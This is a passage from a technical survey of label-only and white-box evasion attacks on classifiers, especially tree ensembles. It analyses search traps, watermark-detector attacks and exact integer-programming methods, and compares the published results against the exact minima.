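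Suppose first that the attacker wants to leave the convex region and measures changes by L1 distance. The multi-line search picks a distance C and queries the points reached by changing a single feature by C, up or down. With D features there are 2D such points, and they are the corners of a diamond around the original. If the classifier detects all the corners, then by convexity it detects everything in the diamond, so no change of size C or less can succeed. If one corner evades detection, the smallest successful change is at most C. The attacker then tries a distance between the current lower and upper bounds.

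In the example, the corners at cost 2 are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and all four keep the original label. At cost 3, the corner (0, 3) gets the other label. The minimum cost is therefore between 2 and 3, and further rounds converge on 2.5.

The four queries at cost 2 give the attacker a certificate, a proof that no smaller change works, from labels alone. Queries alone cannot prove this for an arbitrary classifier, because they could miss a pocket of another class, but a convex region cannot contain such a pocket.

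The query bound depends on L, the number of halvings needed to bring the ratio between the upper and lower bounds down to 1 + ε. The plain search needs at most 2DL queries. A refined version halves about √L times along one direction before it checks the others. If the classifier still detects all the others, the bounds tighten by all those halvings at once. If one of them evades detection, the attacker can permanently discard at least one direction. This version needs O(L + √L · D) queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least D or L queries in the worst case, whichever is larger, which leaves little room for improvement. With 100 features, starting bounds a factor of 1,024 apart and a target ε of 1%, L is 10. The plain search then needs at most 2,000 queries, and the refined one about 1,600.

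These numbers are small because the attacker never reconstructs the boundary. Reconstruction takes few queries for a linear classifier, which has only one weight per feature, but a convex region can have any number of sides. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Rademacher and Goyal that learning a general convex region takes a number of queries exponential in D. An evader only needs one point whose cost is close to the minimum for every classifier that fits the answers so far. Those classifiers may disagree everywhere else, so most sides of a many-sided detected region can stay unknown.

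The search is harder when the attacker wants to reach the convex region. A diamond can touch that region between its corners, so checking only the corners can't show that the diamond misses it. Nelson and colleagues instead sample points at random inside the target region and repeatedly cut away the part that cannot contain a point closer to the original input. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is efficient in theory but hardly practical, since it comes to ten billion for 100 features.

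The distance measure matters just as much. If the detected region is convex and distance is measured in L2, every method needs at least α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case to get within a factor of 1+ε of the minimum distance, where D is the number of features and α = (1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1). With 100 features, getting within a factor of two can take more than a million queries, and getting within 10% can take more than 10³⁷. For example, the detected region could be a ball around the original with a thin slice cut off one side, which leaves it convex. The flat cut is the closest way out, but only a query that lands in the missing slice can reveal it, and in many dimensions there are exponentially many places where the slice could be. A linear classifier avoids this problem under any distance measure because its weights determine the whole boundary.

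These results assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any input, and gets consistent answers. The halving argument also needs the last two assumptions. The results cover a linear SVM but not a kernel SVM, which is linear only in a transformed space. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether an efficient search exists for kernel SVMs.

### The same attack on watermark detectors

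A digital watermark is a faint pattern that an owner adds to an image or recording so that a detector, which outputs yes or no, can recognise copies later. In an oracle attack, someone with access to the detector keeps altering a marked image until the output becomes no, while trying to do little visible damage. A sensitivity attack is an oracle attack that measures how strongly the output depends on each pixel.

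The simplest watermark detectors are linear classifiers. The owner adds a pattern w to the image x, and the detector multiplies each pixel by the matching value in w, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Because the watermark w is also the classifier's list of weights, an attacker who recovers the weights can both remove the watermark from this image and forge it onto others.

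Work on these attacks goes back to at least 1997. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) proved that one of the early methods converges and introduced another that needs no repeated rounds. It appeared five months before Lowd and Meek presented their paper. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) removed the need to know anything about the detection rule by using only the yes-or-no output.

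*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) describes how the attack works. The attacker measures the distance to the decision boundary along a direction, then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. The g(θ) method, which Cheng and colleagues introduced for neural networks twelve years after this attack, is similar but differs mainly in changing the direction at random instead of varying each coordinate in turn. If the boundary is flat, one round finds the smallest change to the input that crosses it.

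Quiring and colleagues add that the attack is guaranteed to reach the optimum only for convex boundaries. The region the attacker wants to reach must also be the convex one. For example, if the original input lies inside a rectangle and the attacker wants to get out, a search that starts at the left wall will end at the nearest point of that wall, even if the right wall is closer.

*Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018), the final version of their account, uses one notation for attacks on machine learning and on digital watermarking. In both fields, the attacker looks for the smallest change t for which f(x + t) returns the answer they want, where f is a classifier or a watermark detector. Stealing a model likewise corresponds to estimating a watermark. The two fields had developed similar attacks and defences largely independently, and the shared notation shows which ones from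 one field can be used in the other.

Three experiments tested such moves. In the first, a neural network trained to imitate a detector served as the substitute in a transfer attack, which removed the watermark from all 250 test images with an error of roughly three steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The second borrowed a defence from machine learning that gives random answers to implausible images. Comesaña and colleagues' attack removed the watermark from all 50 images without the defence and from none with a well-chosen setting of it. Quiring and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the defence, so a more careful attacker might do better.

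The third experiment used a defence from watermarking to protect decision trees against theft. The defence counts queries that fall suspiciously close to a threshold and blocks a sender who makes too many. The thief in this test saw a confidence score that helped to identify the leaf, which gave it more information than a label alone. Without the defence, the thief recovered every leaf of five trees, using between 108 and 9,615 queries. With the defence, the thief recovered between 9% and 20% of the leaves before being blocked. But a thief who knew half the training data and sent 40 ordinary-looking queries for each query used in the attack again recovered every leaf. The defence may be weaker still against evasion, since an attacker who wants to change one label needs to find only a small part of the boundary.

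None of the three experiments ran a watermark attack on a learned classifier. Quiring and colleagues make a good case that the attacks can run on one, because the two problems have the same form. Whether the attacks find small changes still depends on the shape of the classifier's boundary.

### Why the guarantees stop at trees

The linear method fails on the decision tree from the card-payment example. Lowering the amount by 0.02 or the distance from home by 0.05 changes the label of the payment at (0.62, 0.35). If these two crossings lay on a straight boundary, the nearest boundary point would be at about (0.603, 0.343), but the tree still labels that payment "fraud".

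The multi-line search works on this tree because the "fraud" region is a single rectangle and therefore convex. It could fail if the tree had one more "genuine" leaf, for amounts from 0.625 to 0.65 and distances from 0.355 to 0.38. The tree would still classify all four corners of the diamond as "fraud" at a total change of 0.015, so the attacker would conclude that no change that small can succeed. But raising both features by 0.005, a total change of only 0.01, would make the payment "genuine". In a tree ensemble, each class usually fills many boxes, so its region is neither a half-space nor convex.

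Lowd and Meek rule out a general guarantee with an extreme case, a classifier with yes-or-no features that lets exactly two inputs through. The attacker starts with the less desirable of the two and can find the better one only by luck or by trying inputs one after another. With 20 features there are about a million possible inputs, and a single tree with 40 leaves can implement the classifier.

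## What happens at the stepped boundary of a decision tree?

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes whose sides run parallel to the feature axes. Every input in a box ends in the same leaf and gets the same score, so the boundary between two classes follows the sides of the boxes and turns only at right angles. A label-only attack can still measure the distance to this boundary in any direction and use those distances to search for a small change to the input that changes its label. But the search may stop at a point where every short move along the boundary makes the change to the input larger, even though a much smaller change exists elsewhere.

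### The score is flat inside a leaf box

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, describe the set of inputs that reach a leaf as a box, with one interval per feature. Each end of an interval is a threshold on the path to the leaf, or infinity if the path sets no limit on that side. In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the region where those leaves' boxes overlap is also a box. The ensemble's score is constant there because it depends only on which leaves the input reaches.

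This section uses an example tree with two features, a and b, and an original input at (0, 0). If a is above 3, the tree returns the other class. Otherwise, it returns the other class only when a and b are both above 1. The tree has three thresholds and four leaf boxes, two for each class.

Suppose the score for the other class is 0.2 in the two boxes of the original class and 0.9 in the other two. To estimate the slope at (0, 0), a score-based attacker raises and lowers a by 0.001, gets 0.2 both times and calculates a slope of zero. Doing the same for b also gives zero. Both slopes are still zero at (2.9, 0.9), only 0.1 from the boundary. The slope does not exist on a threshold. At (3, 0), the two scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so the attacker calculates a slope of 350, but halving the step would double that estimate.

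The gradient of a random forest is zero almost everywhere and undefined only on the thresholds, although *Boundary on the Table* (2025), a paper on label-only attacks for tabular data, calls it undefined almost everywhere. Either way, it gives an attacker no direction. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that this made ZOO, the finite-difference attack, move almost at random against XGBoost.

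### The distance to the boundary still varies

The score at (0, 0) doesn't show where the boundary is, but the distance to the boundary does. With two features, a direction is an angle, measured here from the a-axis towards the b-axis. The table lists g, the distance at which the class first changes, for several directions from the original input.

| Angle | First crossing | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (3, 0) | 3.00 |
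| 10° | (3, 0.53) | 3.05 |
| 18.4° | (3, 1) | 3.16 |
| 30° | (1.73, 1) | 2.00 |
| 45° | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| 60° | (1, 1.73) | 2.00 |
| 80° | (1, 5.67) | 5.76 |

When an attacker turns from 30° to 31°, g falls from 2.00 to 1.94, so the attacker knows to keep turning the same way. Labels alone are enough to measure this drop, because g is the distance at which the label changes. The smallest L2 perturbation is at 45° and ends just past the corner (1, 1), at a distance of about 1.41, because both features have to exceed 1.

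For a tree, the best point is typically a corner. Zhang and colleagues note that once a box is known, its nearest point is easy to find by moving each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearer end and leaving the others unchanged. The smallest perturbation therefore changes only the features that must cross a threshold, each by just enough to cross it. Against a linear classifier, by contrast, the smallest L2 change alters every feature with a non-zero weight.

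### Where a search gets stuck

In the table, g has two low points, at 0° and 45°, with a peak of 3.16 between them. A search that starts at 10° and always turns towards smaller distances ends at 0°, where the distance is 3, more than twice the smallest possible. To follow the boundary from (3, 0) to the corner at (1, 1), an attacker must first move up the vertical part of the boundary to (3, 1), which raises the distance from 3 to 3.16. The distance falls only after the turn. An attack that takes small steps and accepts only shorter changes will therefore not get from (3, 0) to the corner.

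Lines from the original can meet the boundary at any angle between −90° and 90°, and about 60% of these angles fall in the trap, on the wrong side of the peak. Cheng and colleagues, whose attack minimises g, reduce the risk by measuring g in 100 random directions and starting from the one with the smallest value. This would almost certainly avoid the trap with two features, but 100 directions sample very little of the space when there are hundreds.

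The Boundary Attack could in principle escape from (3, 0), because it takes random sideways steps at a constant distance from the original. A sideways step slightly longer than 1 can land above b = 1, in the other class. But most sideways steps near (3, 0) land in the original class, so the attack shortens its steps, which makes a step past b = 1 less and less likely.

The trap also depends on the distance measure. Under L1, the distance rises from 3 at (3, 0) to 4 at (3, 1), so the climb is steeper. The corner (1, 1) is at a distance of 2. Under L-infinity, every point on the wall between (3, 0) and (3, 1) is exactly 3 away, so an attack has no slope to follow and would have to move along the wall by chance before the distance began to fall.

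Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three small trees whose scores are summed. A label-only attack at one corner of the boundary can reach a closer corner only through the point (5, 10), which is further from the original input than the corner it is leaving. They conclude that such attacks "easily fall into local optimum" on tree ensembles. Their own attack avoids many of these optima by moving from box to box instead of along the boundary, but it needs access to the trees' structure.

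### One step of HopSkipJump

Suppose HopSkipJump has reached (3, 0.5), which is 3.04 from (0, 0), and estimates the normal perfectly. The boundary there is vertical, so the normal is (1, 0), and a step of length 1 along it leads to (4, 0.5). A binary search along the line from there to (0, 0) ends at (3, 0.375), at a distance of 3.02.

The attack has made progress, but towards the trap. Each further step of length 1 multiplies b by three quarters, so the next step ends at (3, 0.281) and the sequence converges to (3, 0). The real algorithm takes longer first steps, so it would get there sooner. More queries per step would not help, because the estimate of the normal was already exact.

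If the attack starts at (2, 1) instead, it finds the smallest perturbation in a single step. The boundary there is horizontal, so the normal is (0, 1). A step of length 1 along the normal leads to (2, 2), and the line from there back to the original input crosses the boundary at (1, 1).

The boundary has no single normal at the corner itself, but the estimate is still sensible. A quarter of the random probes land in the other class, and the signed average of all the probes points along the diagonal, away from the original. The estimate becomes unreliable with more features. At a corner where ten thresholds meet, a probe lands in the other class only if it moves all ten features the right way, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. With the 100 probes of HopSkipJump's first step, there is a 91% chance that all of them keep the original label, in which case their average contains no information about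 direction.

### Is the distance continuous?

Cheng and colleagues justify their method by saying that g is "usually continuous", meaning that a small change in direction usually changes the distance to the boundary only a little. They support this with a plot of g for a boosted-tree boundary in two features. *Sign-OPT* (2019), which introduced the later version of the attack, describes g as "usually smooth".

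The example tree supports the claim that g is continuous, but not that it is smooth. Its g has no jumps between −90° and 90°, but it bends sharply at 18.4° and 45°. A jump would appear if the tree were altered slightly so that the class changed only when a and b were both between 1 and 2, or when a was above 3. The other class would then include a square surrounded by the original class, with another boundary behind it at a = 3.

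A line from the original that passes just above the island's lower right corner, (2, 1), enters the island near that corner, at a distance of about 2.24. A line just below the corner misses the island and continues to the wall, which it meets at about (3, 1.5), a distance of 3.35. However small the angle between the two lines, g changes by about 1.12. The jump is larger at the upper left corner, (1, 2), where g changes from 2.24 to 6.71.

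The claim holds if "usually" means "for almost every direction", because g jumps at only two angles and is continuous at every other angle that reaches the boundary. But a search moves through many directions and may have to cross a jump. Classifiers other than trees can have such jumps too. For example, a round island in front of a wall would produce them at the angles where a line just touches the island's edge.

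The jump is harder to use because the attack starts its search for the boundary at the previous distance and moves in steps of 1%. Suppose the current line passes just below the corner and meets the wall at 3.35, and the attacker nudges it upwards so that it cuts through the island. The query at 3.35 returns the original class, because the point is past the island and just short of the wall. The attack then moves outwards, finds the wall again and records a distance of about 3.35, although the true g is 2.24.

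In the opposite direction, the attack does detect the jump. If the current line enters the island at 2.24 and a nudge makes it miss, the attack moves outwards about 41 times before it reaches the wall, records a much longer distance and turns back. The procedure therefore keeps an attacker from losing an island they have already found, but doesn't help an attacker who is about to find one.

Sign-OPT's one-query test fails in the same way. It checks the label at the old distance, gets the original class and records the new direction as worse. *Sign-OPT* states in a footnote that binary search for g works only in a small local region. A fine enough scan outwards from the original input would find the island, but scanning every direction this way would use up most of the queries that the one-query test saves.

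### What this does to the convergence proofs

The table compares the assumptions behind the two algorithms with the two example trees.

| Algorithm | Assumption | Tree without the island | Tree with the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising g, faster rate | The slope of g changes gradually | Fails at the two bends | Fails |
| Minimising g, slower rate | The slope of g is bounded | Holds if the search stays within a fixed distance | Fails at the jumps |
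| Minimising g, both rates | The attack measures g with only a tiny error | Holds | Fails: it can record 3.35 for 2.24 |
| HopSkipJump | The score has a gradually changing gradient that is not zero on the boundary | Fails | Fails |

The first version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues states more plainly that the method converges "as long as the boundary is smooth". A tree's boundary is smooth only if it has no corners, so the proof does not cover the boosted models on which they tested the attack. The evidence that the attack works on those models is experimental.

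Even where their assumptions hold, the proofs guarantee only a point where no small turn shortens the distance to first order, and (3, 0) is such a point. Rounding off the corners of the first tree and replacing each jump in its score with a steep ramp would make the assumptions of both proofs hold near the trap. The trap would remain, because it is caused by the shape of the boundary rather than the missing gradient.

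Neural networks can have traps too. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted HopSkipJump attack may end in a "bad local minimum" if it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class. Trees probably differ from neural networks in degree. *SurFree* (2020), which describes another label-only attack, cites experimental evidence that the boundaries of deep networks are rather smooth and only slightly curved, so a flat surface approximates them well locally. A tree's boundary is perfectly flat along each wall, but the flat approximation fails at the corners.

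### Traps and islands in trained models

The two example trees are artificial, but trained ensembles show both problems. *BOSH* (2019) measured how much the starting point matters for one image of a handwritten digit. From about 400 random starts, Sign-OPT ended at L2 distances between 0.5 and 1.5 on a boosted-tree model, and between 1.36 and 1.55 on a neural network. The worst start therefore gave a change three times as large as the best on the trees, but only about 14% larger on the network. One image is weak evidence, but the contrast is what we would expect from the geometry.

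Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, looked for glitches, which are closely related to islands. They define a glitch as a narrow range of a single feature in which the model's output changes abruptly and then changes back. In an XGBoost model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant, the predicted risk drops sharply and then rises again as one measure of cell shape increases slightly, with all other features fixed. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every published tree ensemble they examined.

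A glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one at each end of the narrow range. Chandra and colleagues state this for thresholds in two different trees, but a single tree that splits twice on the feature can also produce a glitch, as in the island example. Each added tree brings new thresholds, so the number of places where a glitch could occur grows quickly with ensemble size.

Glitches were much rarer near real inputs. Across ten models, Chandra and colleagues found 5,440 cases in which a small change to a test input altered its class, but only 177 glitches in the same neighbourhoods. Three of the models had none there. An attacker who stays close to a real input will therefore rarely meet one. But the count probably understates the problem for a label-only attack, because most of the neighbourhoods extended only 0.004 from the test input, on features scaled from 0 to 1, and a search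 that starts from an example of another class covers a far larger region. The count also leaves out islands that are narrow only when several features change together.

### The experiment on boosted trees

Cheng and colleagues ran their attack on two LightGBM models. One separates two kinds of particle collision in the HIGGS dataset, and the other recognises the handwritten digits of MNIST. The HIGGS model has 255 trees with up to 500 leaves each. Its AUC is 0.8457, which means it correctly ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, about 85% of the time. The MNIST model has 100 trees with up to 100 leaves each and classifies 98.09% of test images correctly. The attack was untargeted and minimised the L2 distance.

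| Dataset | Queries | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.3458 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.2179 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.1704 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.6113 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.5576 |
| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.5505 |

On the digits, a change of 0.55 spread over 784 pixels averages about five steps per pixel on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The HIGGS change of 0.17 is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues state that they scaled all images to run from 0 to 1, but they give no scale for the HIGGS features, so the change could be large or small.

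On HIGGS, the average change halved between the smallest and largest query budgets and was still falling at the end. On MNIST, it fell by 10% overall, and by only about 1% over the last 20,000 queries. A search levels off like this either when it has found the smallest change or when it is stuck, and the attacker cannot tell which from the labels.

The size of the steps may explain part of the contrast. If every tree used all its leaves, the digit model would have about 13 splits per pixel and the HIGGS model about 4,500 for each of its 28 features, though many of those would share a value. A boundary with many small steps can be almost smooth at the scale of an attack that probes it from further away, but the corners matter more when the steps are few and large.

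*BOSH* later reran the attack on the same two models. The HIGGS result was almost the same, at 0.169, and many starting points reduced it to 0.103. The original figure was thus at least 65% larger than necessary. On the digits, the rerun averaged 0.952, compared with 0.55 originally, and many starting points reduced it only to 0.722. A different choice of test images or starting directions could explain some of the gap between the two runs, but the gap is too large to ignore. Exact calculations on other boosted models have found changes far smaller than any of these.

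Kantchelian and colleagues had already used an exact method to find small perturbations for tree ensembles in 2016, with full access to the model, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in presenting their result as the first to uncover the vulnerability of boosted trees. Their experiment showed that an attacker could fool boosted trees using labels alone, in about 30,000 queries or fewer. That finding holds whichever digit figure is right.

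The comparison with neural networks is much less reliable. In the same paper, the attack on a convolutional network that classifies the same digits needed an average change of 1.188 after 22,940 queries and 1.011 after 126,486. A white-box attack on the network needed 0.992. Taken at face value, the boosted model was fooled by a change about half as large. Cheng and colleagues stress that this happened despite the two models' similar accuracy, but the boosted model made nearly four times as many errors as the network, which was right on 99.5% of test images.

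These distances are also all upper bounds, so one being lower than another does not prove that the true smallest change is smaller. The white-box result makes it less likely that every attack missed much smaller perturbations for the network, but it does not rule this out. The comparison also involves only one model of each kind and one dataset, with no neural network tested on HIGGS. Most importantly, it depends on the figure of 0.55. If the rerun's 0.952 is closer to what the attack normally achieves, the boosted model's average is only about 6% below the network's 1.011.

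## How close do label-only attacks come to the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble?

Label-only attacks come fairly close to the smallest perturbation on small tree ensembles with few features, but on large ensembles with hundreds of features, the perturbations they find are several times larger than necessary, and sometimes more than ten times. Researchers can measure this excess because they can often calculate the smallest perturbation exactly when they have full access to the ensemble.

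*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out that a tree ensemble divides the input space into a finite number of boxes. The smallest perturbation that fools the ensemble ends at the nearest box with a different label, so it can be calculated. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact answers take a lot of computation but are generally possible for trees, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks.

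### The exact answer for one tree

For a single tree, an evaluator can find the smallest change by measuring the distance from the input to every leaf box of another class and taking the minimum. The previous section's example tree returns the other class if a is above 3, or if a and b are both above 1. From the input at (0, 0), the box beyond a = 3 is 3 away under every distance measure. The box beyond the corner (1, 1) is 2 away under L1, 1.41 under L2 and 1 under L-infinity, so the corner is closest under all three. A label-only search can get stuck at (3, 0), on the edge of the farther box, but the evaluator avoids this by comparing both boxes. A tree with 500 leaves needs at most 499 such calculations.

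An earlier white-box method also uses the tree's structure but can miss the smallest change. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) start at the leaf that the original input reaches, go up to its parent, and look for a leaf of another class under the parent's other branch. If there is none, they go up another level. They then change the features that the tree tests on the way to the new leaf.

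This search finds a leaf that is close in the tree but may not be close in the input space. Suppose the original input has a = 2.9 and b = 0, and the example tree tests whether a is above 3, then whether a is above 1, then whether b is above 1. The nearest leaf in the tree differs only in the test on b, so the search raises b to just over 1. Raising a by just over 0.1 would have been enough, but the leaf this reaches branches off at the first test, so it is farther away in the tree. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not explicitly minimise the change.

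Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, compared this leaf search and Cheng and colleagues' label-only attack with the exact smallest change. They used single trees trained on nine datasets, with 100 correctly classified inputs from each, and averaged the L-infinity sizes of the changes. Even on these single trees, the label-only attack's average was 31% to 99% above the exact one. The leaf search's was 15% to almost 400% above. The leaf search did worse than the label-only attack on eight of the nine datasets, though only slightly on one of them, so reading the model does not guarantee a better result.

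### Many trees as an integer program

Listing the boxes becomes impractical as the number of trees grows. Ten trees with eight leaves each allow over a billion combinations of leaves. Many of these combinations are unreachable by any input, but a model with hundreds of trees still has far too many reachable ones to list.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) expresses the problem of finding the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Standard software can then search for the minimum.

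The program has one variable for each threshold and one for each leaf. In the example tree, p₁ is 1 if a is at most 1, p₂ is 1 if a is at most 3, and p₃ is 1 if b is at most 1. Otherwise they are 0. The leaf variables l₁ to l₄ show which leaf the input reaches. Leaf 1 holds inputs with a up to 1. Leaves 2 and 3 hold those with a between 1 and 3, with b up to 1 in leaf 2 and above 1 in leaf 3. Leaf 4 holds inputs with a above 3. Suppose leaves 1 and 2, which belong to the original class, have a score of −1, and leaves 3 and 4 have a score of +1. The full program for an original input at (0, 0) is then:

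| Part of the program | In the example |
|---|---|
| Thresholds are in order | p₁ ≤ p₂ |
| The input reaches exactly one leaf | l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 |
| The leaf agrees with the test a ≤ 3 | l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = p₂ |
| The leaf agrees with the test a ≤ 1 | l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ − l₃ |
| The leaf agrees with the test b ≤ 1 | l₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₃ |
| The class changes | −l₁ − l₂ + l₃ + l₄ ≥ 0 |
| Minimise the L1 distance | 4 − p₁ − 2p₂ − p₃ |

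The threshold order rules out an input with a below 1 but above 3. The weights in the last row give the amount each crossing adds to the size of the change, which is 1 when a passes 1 and another 2 if it also passes 3. The solver picks the corner because going there sets p₁ and p₃ to 0 for a total change of 2, while going past a = 3 sets p₁ and p₂ to 0 for a total of 3.

For L2, the weights use squared distances, and the minimum is again 2, which gives a distance of about 1.41. For L-infinity, the program adds a variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature, and minimises that variable. Each additional tree adds its own leaf variables and constraints, but all the trees share the threshold variables. The class constraint sums the scores of the leaves reached in all the trees.

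The program grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the time needed to solve it can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble.

Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into trees. The task in 3-SAT is to find values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each clause becomes a small tree with one feature per variable. The single path on which the clause fails ends in a leaf whose value is minus the number of clauses, and every other leaf has value +1. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13, while one that fails a single clause scores 12 − 13 = −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method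 that could quickly find such inputs for any ensemble could also quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

This result covers the worst case, and the problem is often easier for trained ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues solved the program for a boosted model of 1,000 trees and a random forest of 80, both trained to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. On 100 images that every model in the study classified correctly, the two tree ensembles were fooled by the smallest changes under every distance measure. Linear classifiers took larger changes to fool, even though they made several times as many test errors.

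Fooling the ensembles also took smaller changes than fooling a neural network and a kernel SVM with about the same accuracy. This comparison is less certain because the distances for the network and the SVM are only upper bounds, but it is better evidence that trees are fragile than Cheng and colleagues' comparison, which had upper bounds on both sides. The exact method failed on one model, a boosted ensemble trained to resist attack, where the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine.

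### Faster methods that read the model

Yang and colleagues proposed a region-based attack that works on both tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers, because both divide the input space into flat-sided regions, each with a single label. With one neighbour, each stored example has its own region, made up of the inputs closer to it than to any other example. The exact version of the attack finds the point nearest to the original input in every region with a different label. This is practical for one neighbour or one tree, but with three neighbours, 1,000 stored examples can produce up to 166 million regions.

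The approximate version searches only regions that contain nearby training examples of another class, 50 for nearest neighbours and 100 for random forests. With one neighbour, its average change was within 5% of the exact version's on all nine datasets. The label-only attack's average change was 1.4 to 4.8 times the exact version's, so it did worse here than on single trees.

On random forests, the exact version was too slow to run. The approximate version found smaller changes than the label-only attack on five datasets and larger ones on three, and they tied to three decimal places on the remaining one. Without exact answers, either method's changes could be far from the minimum. On larger models, the approximate version can find changes much larger than the minimum. Zhang and colleagues ran it on boosted trees trained on MNIST and got an average L-infinity change of 0.983, almost the full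 range of a pixel, when the exact average was 0.014. This is probably because the nearest image of another digit is far away, and with so many trees the box around it is tiny.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, the leaf-tuple attack, describes an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one in each tree. With three trees, the list might be (4, 5, 9), and replacing leaf 5 with leaf 8 of the same tree would give (4, 8, 9). An input with the new list exists only if the three leaf boxes overlap.

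The attack starts from 20 random misclassified inputs and uses binary search to bring each one closer to the original. It then tries replacing one leaf at a time. Among the lists that still give the wrong class, it moves to the one whose box is nearest to the original input, and it repeats this until no single replacement helps. It then makes small random changes to try to get past that point. It returns the best result from the 20 starts.

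The attack only needs to check trees with a threshold that keeps the current point away from the original. On MNIST, this left an average of 368 possible replacements per step, and it took about 159 steps.

In a single tree, every other leaf is one replacement away, so the attack finds the smallest change that fools the tree. With more trees, it can get stuck, because changing one tree's leaf may bring the input closer to the original but restore the original class unless a second tree's leaf changes at the same time.

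In a test on MNIST, the size of the change depended on which moves the search could make. Moving one feature at a time gave an average L2 change of 0.229, and replacing one leaf at a time gave 0.108. A broader search that also let other trees' leaves change as a side effect reached 0.081 but took 23 times as long. These figures exclude the random changes at the end, which helped the leaf-tuple attack reach 0.072. The exact minimum averaged 0.043.

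### Label-only attacks against the exact answer

The most useful comparison comes from the same paper, in which Zhang and colleagues attacked boosted-tree models for nine datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, using two label-only methods, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. They also ran the leaf-tuple attack, the exact program and a score-based attack called Cube. Cube changes a few features at random, as far as the permitted distance allows, and keeps any change that lowers the score of the correct class.

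The table shows the average L-infinity change and the time per input for four of the datasets. The breast-cancer model classifies tumours, and the webspam model classifies web pages.

| | Breast cancer | HIGGS | Webspam | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 | 28 | 254 | 784 |
| Trees | 4 | 300 | 100 | 200 per class |
| Sign-OPT (labels) | 0.258 (0.3 s) | 0.009 (0.5 s) | 0.013 (1.0 s) | 0.195 (3.7 s) |
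| HopSkipJump (labels) | 0.256 (0.07 s) | 0.012 (0.2 s) | 0.023 (0.4 s) | 0.117 (28.7 s) |
| Cube (scores) | 0.530 (0.2 s) | 0.005 (0.9 s) | 0.003 (0.9 s) | 0.056 (4.4 s) |
| Leaf-tuple (whole model) | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.001 (0.05 s) | 0.029 (0.2 s) |
| Exact (whole model) | 0.222 (0.01 s) | 0.004 (52 min) | 0.0008 (27.5 s) | 0.014 (375 s) |

Most averages cover 500 test inputs, or all 137 for breast cancer. The exact method was so slow on HIGGS and MNIST that its averages there cover only 50 inputs. HopSkipJump's running time fluctuated, and the paper reports a time of 1.8 seconds on MNIST elsewhere.

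On the breast-cancer data, both label-only attacks, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, came within about 16% of the smallest change that fools the ensemble, as found by the exact method. On MNIST, Sign-OPT's average change was 14 times the exact method's and HopSkipJump's was 8 times. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the largest change to any pixel averaged about 4 for the exact method, 30 for HopSkipJump and 50 for Sign-OPT. Access to scores helped Cube on MNIST, where its average was 4 times the exact method's, but Cube did worst of all on breast cancer.

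Label-only attacks seem to do much worse on models with more features. On the five datasets with at most 54 features, the better of the two attacks found changes that averaged between 1.15 and 2.25 times the exact minimum. On the four datasets with more than 200 features, the average was between 4 and 16 times the minimum. The models with more features also tend to have more trees, so the number of trees could also explain the difference.

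The gap also depends on the distance measure. On MNIST, Sign-OPT's average change was 14 times the exact minimum under L-infinity, 28 times under L2 and 110 times under L1. One possible explanation is that Sign-OPT, without access to the trees' thresholds, also changes many pixels that don't affect the label. These extra changes add to the L1 distance but need not raise the L-infinity distance.

The exact L2 average on MNIST, 0.043, is also far below the 0.55 and 0.722 that Cheng and colleagues and *BOSH* reported for label-only attacks on another boosted digit model. That model was smaller, so its true minimum could be larger, but the gap is so wide that those attacks probably also missed much smaller changes.

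Zhang and colleagues' set-up put the label-only attacks at somewhat of a disadvantage. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump each started from one misclassified input, while Cube and the leaf-tuple attack started from 20, and extra starts can help an attack find a smaller change. The paper also reports running times instead of total queries, so it doesn't show how much a larger query budget would have helped. Both label-only attacks date from 2019, and newer ones may get closer to the smallest change, although they were developed mainly on image networks. For random forests, the paper compares only Cube and the leaf-tuple attack with the exact smallest change. The leaf-tuple attack came within 17% of it on every dataset.

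### How the excess distorts an evaluation

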